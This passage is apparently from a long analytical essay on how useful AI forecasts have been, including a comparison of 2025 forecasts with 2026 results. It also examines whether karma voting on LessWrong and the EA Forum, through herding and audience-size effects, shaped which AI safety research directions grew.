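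Another critic pointed out that Rosenberg had counted influence as a benefit, although an official who acts on a forecast can make a worse decision. One commenter feared that the institute had weakened AI companies' safety rules, because superforecasters tend to think extinction is unlikely. Rosenberg replied that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists had so far largely agreed. When the Swift Centre mentioned helping AI companies with decisions, a reader similarly objected that working with the companies at all probably did harm by helping them move faster.

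Two other defenders did not rely on secret cases. One, a superforecaster who worked at the charitable funder Founders Pledge, knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. The employee thought the benefit of forecasting came from writing a precise question, finding out where colleagues disagree, and recording a number they can revise. If so, money spent on greater accuracy is largely wasted, and funders might do more good by paying institutions to make forecasting a habit.

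Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects predictions about social science experiments, said she would no longer run an experiment without using forecasts to help decide how many participants it needs. If researchers expect a small effect, they need a larger sample to detect it. In her data, averaging forecasts reduced the squared error by about 60%, and averaging just five gave much of that benefit. She was also planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. Such a trial would be a better answer to Abramovitch than citations are, because it would compare people who saw a forecast with similar people who did not.

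### Planning a career around a date

Rosenberg argued that forecasts of when AGI will arrive affect careers, and gave the example of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that uses them in its career advice. In March 2025 its co-founder Benjamin Todd argued in an article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, mainly because four causes of progress, including training on more data and giving models more time to think, would keep working until at least 2028. People who changed jobs after reading the article may have been persuaded by this reasoning rather than by the median date in a crowd forecast. Rosenberg did not say how many people had changed careers because of any forecast.

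Some people may have changed their plans for the worse. In 2025 the leader of PauseAI US complained on the EA Forum that people were abandoning good projects because the projects might not reach their full value until 2029, then spending months looking for faster ones that were usually worse. The leader thought these people were treating the median date for AGI as a deadline, as though work unfinished by then would have no value.

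Suppose a training programme is worth 10 units if AGI arrives after 2029 but only 2 if it arrives sooner. A quicker project is worth 4 either way. If both timings are equally likely, the programme's expected value is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6,

so it is the better choice. Someone who treats the median as a deadline will compare 2 with 4 and choose the quick project. The quick project becomes better only if the chance of early AGI is above 75%. A forecast that moves from 50% to 60% should not change this person's plans, but one that moves from 50% to 80% should.

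The leader based the complaint on personal observation, without a count, and ran a campaign that suited almost any timeline. But a critic of the post agreed that people plan too much around a median year. The critic still thought well-grounded forecasts had been very useful for getting governments to take AGI seriously. The leader replied that dates cause panic and encourage people to quibble about the forecast instead of looking at the evidence of danger.

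Forecasting has also helped some forecasters get jobs. A lawyer said he would never have worked with Epoch AI without his record on Metaculus. A sceptic replied that the lawyer had merely used a forecasting record to get a job that involved forecasting, though the lawyer said most of his report on robot production was research other than forecasting. Defenders of forecasting also named former top forecasters who had joined METR or helped write *AI 2027*. These forecasters might have done well anyway.

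### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts, including his own, with what had happened since early 2025:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
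| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were far too low, even though he had been more optimistic than most people on his expert panel. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggested that when they promised something in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18. *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extreme, was one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the speed it described. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that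 the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027.

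He said his early forecasts were wrong partly because he couldn't tell whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He had also misread benchmark scores. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so progress can be rapid even when scores are low.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, so they did not underestimate everything. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Several of his measures are also closely related, as the tournament's benchmark questions were.

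Other forecasters did much better over part of the same period. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. That forecast was higher than Todd's for a year later. The median forecasts were 12.6 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. "Almost everyone" in Todd's title is therefore too strong for short-range benchmark forecasts, though even in this survey the larger errors were underestimates of progress.

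### Did the forecasts make people complacent?

Forecasters have not always erred in the same direction. Open Philanthropy (2023) cited an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that had resolved by July 2021. The analysis found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. A reader who discounted AI forecasts because of that record would have been badly prepared for 2022 and 2023, when, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, most experts were surprised by how much language models improved. Hadshar (2023) reported in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had put the chance of very powerful AI by 2030 at only 1% to 3%.

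A forecast that predicts AGI too late can still make people more alert if they had expected it even later. Suppose a forecast puts AGI in 2035 and it arrives in 2030. A civil servant who had expected it in 2060 will start preparing earlier after reading the forecast, but a safety researcher who had expected it in 2029 may relax. The Metaculus medians, which had reached the early 2030s by 2023, probably made most outsiders more alert, since AI researchers were giving much later dates.

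There is little direct evidence of the second effect among people who worked on AI safety. Open Philanthropy rewarded the tournament's reassuring forecasts but did not adopt them, and the complaint about careers was that people were rushing.

Forecasts that are too alarming can also do harm. Abramovitch expected *AI 2027* to make AI safety advocates look like the boy who cried wolf. In the scenario, a robot economy fills large parts of the ocean by early 2030, and he offered to bet that it would cover less than 20% of the oceans at the end of 2032. One of the scenario's authors agreed that Abramovitch would probably win, but gave him about a one-in-three chance of losing.

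Rosenberg thinks it is useful to know that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI, but says decision-makers would benefit more from knowing whom to trust. His institute is now using its expert panel to look for people with good records on AI. Todd's results show why one good year may not be enough to find them. He had corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts improved, so his earlier scores would have understated how good a guide he was to 2026.

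## Did popularity change what was researched?

Karma could have distorted AI safety research only if researchers, or the people who hired and paid them, took notice of scores, and if those scores differed from the judgement of careful readers. Otherwise, karma would only have directed people to work that those readers would have recommended anyway. The scores might differ because voters copy one another, which is the easiest of these possibilities to test by experiment.

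### Does one vote lead to another?

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social influence bias* (2013), an experiment on a news site that resembled Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments a fake upvote, a fake downvote or no fake vote. According to MIT News, a fake upvote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it and raised its final score by 25% on average. A fake downvote attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from readers who seemed to be correcting it, and the two roughly cancelled out.

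The fake upvote might have attracted more people who were inclined to like things, or it might have made the same people like the comment more. Users voted many times during the experiment, so the researchers could compare how the same groups behaved with and without the fake vote. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reported little sign of the first effect and some evidence of the second, so at least some readers had changed their opinion of the comment.

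It is unclear how far this applies to LessWrong. The effect appeared on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT or general news. AI safety has something in common with both groups. LessWrong also ranks posts by score, so an early upvote there brings more readers as well as more sympathetic ones. A single strong vote can be worth up to 16 points. But some forum readers vote against the crowd. Toby Tremlett said he might have downvoted a short EA Forum post if it had had 60 points, but not when it had only 1, as it did when he found it.

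*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar test on Reddit itself, where votes do affect ranking. A program cast random votes on new posts and comments and checked their scores four days later. One upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average and made the post about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points, but it did not raise the average score for comments. One downvote lowered the average score by 5% for posts and 37% for comments, so Reddit's readers, unlike the other site's, did not make up for unfair downvotes on comments. A few very high scores strongly affect these averages, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

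An 11% gain would make little difference to most posts on LessWrong. If the site divides each score by the post's age to the power of 1.5, the illustrative figure used earlier, a post with 11% more points keeps the same rank for about 7% longer (1.11^(2/3) ≈ 1.07), which adds less than two hours to a day. The gain matters more for posts that are already close to becoming a hit, because a small advantage may decide which of several equally good posts becomes widely read.

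*LW anchoring experiment* describes a similar test that the writer Gwern ran on LessWrong in 2012. Each time Gwern or another participating author published a post, they flipped a coin to decide which of two kinds of comment to leave from a second account. One kind began "Upvoted" and gave a bland reason, such as "very interesting", and the other began "Downvoted" and gave a bland complaint, such as "not enough math". They didn't actually vote. A month later the eight posts with praise averaged 44 karma and the nine with criticism averaged 21. Without one very popular post by Scott Alexander, the average for the praised posts falls to 33. With so few posts, luck could easily produce a gap of that size.

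Alex Turner discussed both this experiment and the 2013 one in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, which proposed hiding a comment's score for the first hour after it is posted. According to a commenter on *Social influence bias and the karma system*, the old LessWrong showed a dot in place of the score on new discussion posts. Oliver Habryka replied to Turner that he reads perhaps a tenth of what he scrolls past and needs the scores to choose. He also uses them to find contributions that a few annoyed readers have unfairly voted below zero, since hardly anyone will see a post once it reaches −5. When someone suggested testing Turner's idea on some of the users, the reply was that such tests are very difficult on social sites and that the developer who ran them had learned almost nothing from them in hundreds of hours.

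Specialists may be harder to sway than casual readers. *Culling the herd* (2016), an experiment with "likes" on a video-on-demand service, tentatively suggests that ratings influence people less when they have other information about quality. In *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (2023), Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues looked for copying among reviewers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They asked either the most or the least favourable reviewer to open the discussion of each of 1,544 borderline papers, and found no evidence that this choice affected which papers the conference accepted.

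But those reviewers had all written their reviews before they saw anyone else's, while forum readers usually see the score first. A reader of Turner's post suggested giving extra weight to votes from people who had chosen to hide the scores, to get closer to the conference's method.

### Do high scores mark good work?

Even if nobody copied anyone, karma would favour some subjects over others. At the end of 2022, two of the EA Forum's staff pointed out that the ten posts with the most karma that year were all about the effective altruism movement itself, although such posts had received less than a third of all karma. They attributed this to the size of the audience. Suppose AI, animal welfare and global health each have 300 different readers, and a fifth of the people interested in a post upvote it. An excellent technical post on AI gets 60 votes, while a post about the movement, which interests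 all 900 readers, gets 180.

The staff worried about how this affects what people write. They imagined an author who explains a problem with randomised trials and gets some appreciation, then writes a quick post about the forum's font and gets a lot of karma. The author may conclude that the community values the second post more, and gradually write more posts like it.

The forum already penalized posts about the movement in its front-page ranking, and in early 2023 it moved them to their own section. This reduces their extra visibility but doesn't change the karma writers earn from them, so a writer who cares about karma still has a reason to prefer broad subjects.

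Some readers thought there was little to fix. One considered a high score a reliable sign that a post would be interesting and easy to follow, and thought karma missed many good posts but promoted few bad ones. Another often read posts about the movement because they took less energy, but saved almost all upvotes for technical posts in order to nudge everyone, including themselves, towards those.

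The same reasoning applies within AI safety. Nearly anyone on LessWrong can have an opinion on whether humanity is doomed, but far fewer can judge a new method for reading a neural network's internal states. The two top posts of 2022, Yudkowsky's list and Christiano's reply, were about the overall situation and reported no experiments. That fits the staff's explanation, though a general argument can also be useful to more people than a technical result.

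The EA Forum post *Improving Karma* compared karma scores with the forum's Decade Review, in which members rated older posts from −9 to +9. The comparison covered the review's top 150 posts and used each one's rank among the 371 posts with the most karma, adjusted for the forum's growth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

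This correlation is less informative than it looks. More than half of the review's top posts were not among the 371, and the author gave each missing post a karma rank of 1,000. A post that just missed the list therefore counted the same as one that hardly anyone had upvoted, and using a number other than 1,000 would have changed the correlation. The comparison also left out high-karma posts that did badly in the review, which are the most likely to show karma failing. Finally, both rankings came from votes by the same community.

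*Improving Karma* also guessed that a better ranking could be worth about $8 million, with a range from a $9 million loss to a $250 million gain. Its main example was an EA Forum writer's critical review of Open Philanthropy's $200 million bet on criminal justice reform. With a stronger incentive, the writer might have published it two years earlier, and the funder might then have spent $1 million to $30 million less. Karma could plausibly affect what people investigate in this way, but the figures are guesses. A commenter suggested the sounder method of going through the top posts and counting how many had led to something valuable.

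In *Norms and features for the Forum*, technicalities (2022) judged the reasoning in a sample of 20 high-karma posts and estimated that about 30% of such posts have significant problems, with a range of 10% to 50%. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell from this estimate whether high-karma posts are better or worse reasoned than low-karma ones.

Karma predicted the winners of one essay contest better than prediction markets did. In 2022 Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays on causes it might fund, and Manifold opened markets on whether each entry would win first or second prize. Nine of the ten entries with the most karma won a prize or an honourable mention, compared with seven of the ten that Manifold's traders rated highest. Some of those traders may have been copying the karma. An Open Philanthropy employee said that blind, independent review had dominated the decision,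 so the judges were probably not just following the votes.

However, the ten highest-karma entries included only two of the four main winners. The figure of nine out of ten is also hard to judge without knowing what share of all entries got an honourable mention. The four winning essays were about pesticides, violence against women, sickle cell disease and shareholder activism, so the contest is a poor guide to how well voters judge technical work on AI.

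### From the forums to research

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of how people in AI safety develop and spread ideas through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and extinction risks had merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge, and that its members had carried its ideas into companies, universities and policy. To illustrate this, they imagined a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models and spends their free time reading safety research that other members have posted.

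This is a good account of how a forum could influence research, but the student is hypothetical. The study was designed to describe the community, not to measure causes, and it did not examine parallel groups in depth, such as researchers on AI's present harms. It also did not separate the effect of votes from the effect of having a forum. If LessWrong had abolished karma in 2009, the imagined student could still have read the same posts and taken the same job.

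A sharper criticism appeared under a LessWrong post by David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. A commenter wrote that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum lacked machine learning's standards of rigour and so worked like a badly functioning social science, where, the commenter had heard, trends, personality and celebrity strongly influence which research people admire. Another comment listed what such a field would reward: announcing new research directions, inventing "cool terminology", using impressive mathematics that supports no useful claim, and winning the approval of insiders.

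The commenter also mentioned an old critique of similar faults in machine-learning papers, so conferences and peer review had evidently not prevented them. The commenter still saw one reason for hope, that most people in the field care too much about the problem to draw attention away from better work just to advance their careers.

Data on rigour are scarce. For *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The study was a pilot for a larger one, and Navaie was the only rater. With a sample of ten, the true share of papers with an independent check could be as high as 28%. Because the sample was papers rather than forum posts, the way forums work cannot fully explain the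 lack of checking.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* attributes the field's insularity mostly to factors other than karma. One is the slow pace of academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Another is money, since donors with ties to effective altruism pay for much of the independent research and training. Coefficient Giving, also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI.

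Personal ties are a third explanation. Researchers, funders and company staff often live, work and date within the same small circles in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone familiar than "a random person from the internet". High karma might create that familiarity, but so would personal ties such as sharing a house with the person hiring.

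Organizations have sometimes used karma directly in their decisions. The Singularity Institute reportedly counted it when giving points to visiting fellows, and the FTX Future Fund planned to use it to choose which prize entries to read. Neither case is good evidence that karma changed which subjects people studied, because the fellows apparently got their points whatever they wrote about, and the fund collapsed before paying any prizes.

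The forums may also have discouraged some academics from working on alignment. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that the site had endorsed some claims without enough support, such as that AIs will be "rational agents", and that this led established academics to think its users were very confident and knew very little. High scores on such claims would strengthen that impression, since outsiders are likely to read the top posts first and take them as the community's considered view.

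### Agent foundations and interpretability

If forum approval decided what people researched, the directions that forum members favoured early on should have grown the most. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoners, started in a stronger position than interpretability, the study of how existing models work internally. People surveyed before the Alignment Forum opened rated theory like MIRI's slightly above machine-learning research, and in 2021 the forum turned away a researcher who had summarised interpretability papers.

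Interpretability research then surged anyway. Anthropic, founded in 2021, made it one of its main research areas, and in 2024 published a method that found millions of recognisable concepts inside one of its commercial models. That year, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a paper about why academics were joining the field: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." In early 2024, MIRI put communication and policy ahead of technical research.

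This is evidence against the idea that the forums' early preferences determined the field's direction, but it is not decisive, because a survey of 34 people and one rejected application are a poor substitute for a record of votes. LessWrong's voters may have come to favor interpretability before the jobs appeared. To find out, someone would have to compare each research direction's karma with its grants and job offers, month by month.

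Grants don't explain the surge well either. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post that traces research directions through attention and funding, reports that interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In governance research, funding came before the publications. The post concludes that funding and research almost never arrive together.

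But a total for grants leaves out the salaries that AI companies pay their own researchers, which are probably a much larger source of support for interpretability. It also leaves out investment. According to the same post, safety startups received about $268 million of venture capital, and government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Researchers paid by Anthropic would add to interpretability's scientific attention but not to its grants, which could account for much of the gap.

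Hiring by companies therefore looks like a better explanation than karma or grants. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge in the most detailed kind of interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a few people with jobs and money to offer had more influence than thousands of forum voters. Those few people may also read the forums, so popularity could still have had an indirect effect.

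Progress in AI probably also helped interpretability. Once capable language models existed, a newcomer could run an experiment on one and quickly get a result. A theorem about ideal reasoners can take much longer to prove and may not apply to any existing system. Interpretability was still exposed to disappointing results despite its popularity. Around the end of 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was effectively pulling back from some of this work.

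The surge also drew complaints of insularity from researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field concerned with computers and language. They said newcomers to interpretability ignored the field's conferences and kept reinventing its methods. Some of these researchers took up interpretability anyway, because so many students wanted advisers.

People disagree about how much the field's priorities reflect popularity rather than merit. One EA Forum user suspected that "sexy ideas" got too much attention, leading people to focus on general AI at the expense of narrower systems, such as ones that might help someone design a virus. Another user answered that AI safety concentrates on general AI mainly because the arguments for doing so are strong. Karma can't settle this, since voters would reward an idea whether it was appealing or well argued.

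A vote total may also be the wrong measure of popularity. More than a year after LessWrong's relaunch, one contributor argued that to start a new line of work, a writer needs at least a couple of other people who link to it and build on it. That takes some insight and writing skill, but not a large audience. The contributor cited MIRI's approach, Paul Christiano's and, more loosely, mainstream machine learning as examples that had found such a group on LessWrong. On this view, a post with 40 karma that attracts two capable collaborators does more for research than a post with 400 karma that nobody follows up.

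### People without credentials

Reducing the forums' influence could give more influence to others. One EA Forum commenter valued the site because anyone can open an account and perhaps change how effective altruists think about a subject. The commenter thought voting power was only modestly related to other kinds of power in the movement. If the site stopped being useful to people who work in the field, the commenter expected them to move their discussions to private chats, where outsiders would have no say.

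This defence was probably strongest in the early years. According to Krueger, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, so someone who wanted to work on it had few respectable places to publish. Universities now take more interest, but the other routes into the field are crowded. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A free LessWrong account remains one of the easiest ways for an unknown person to show an idea to people who might use it. But being able to post does not guarantee readers, and a forum can be harder to get into than an AI conference, as the researcher refused by the Alignment Forum found.
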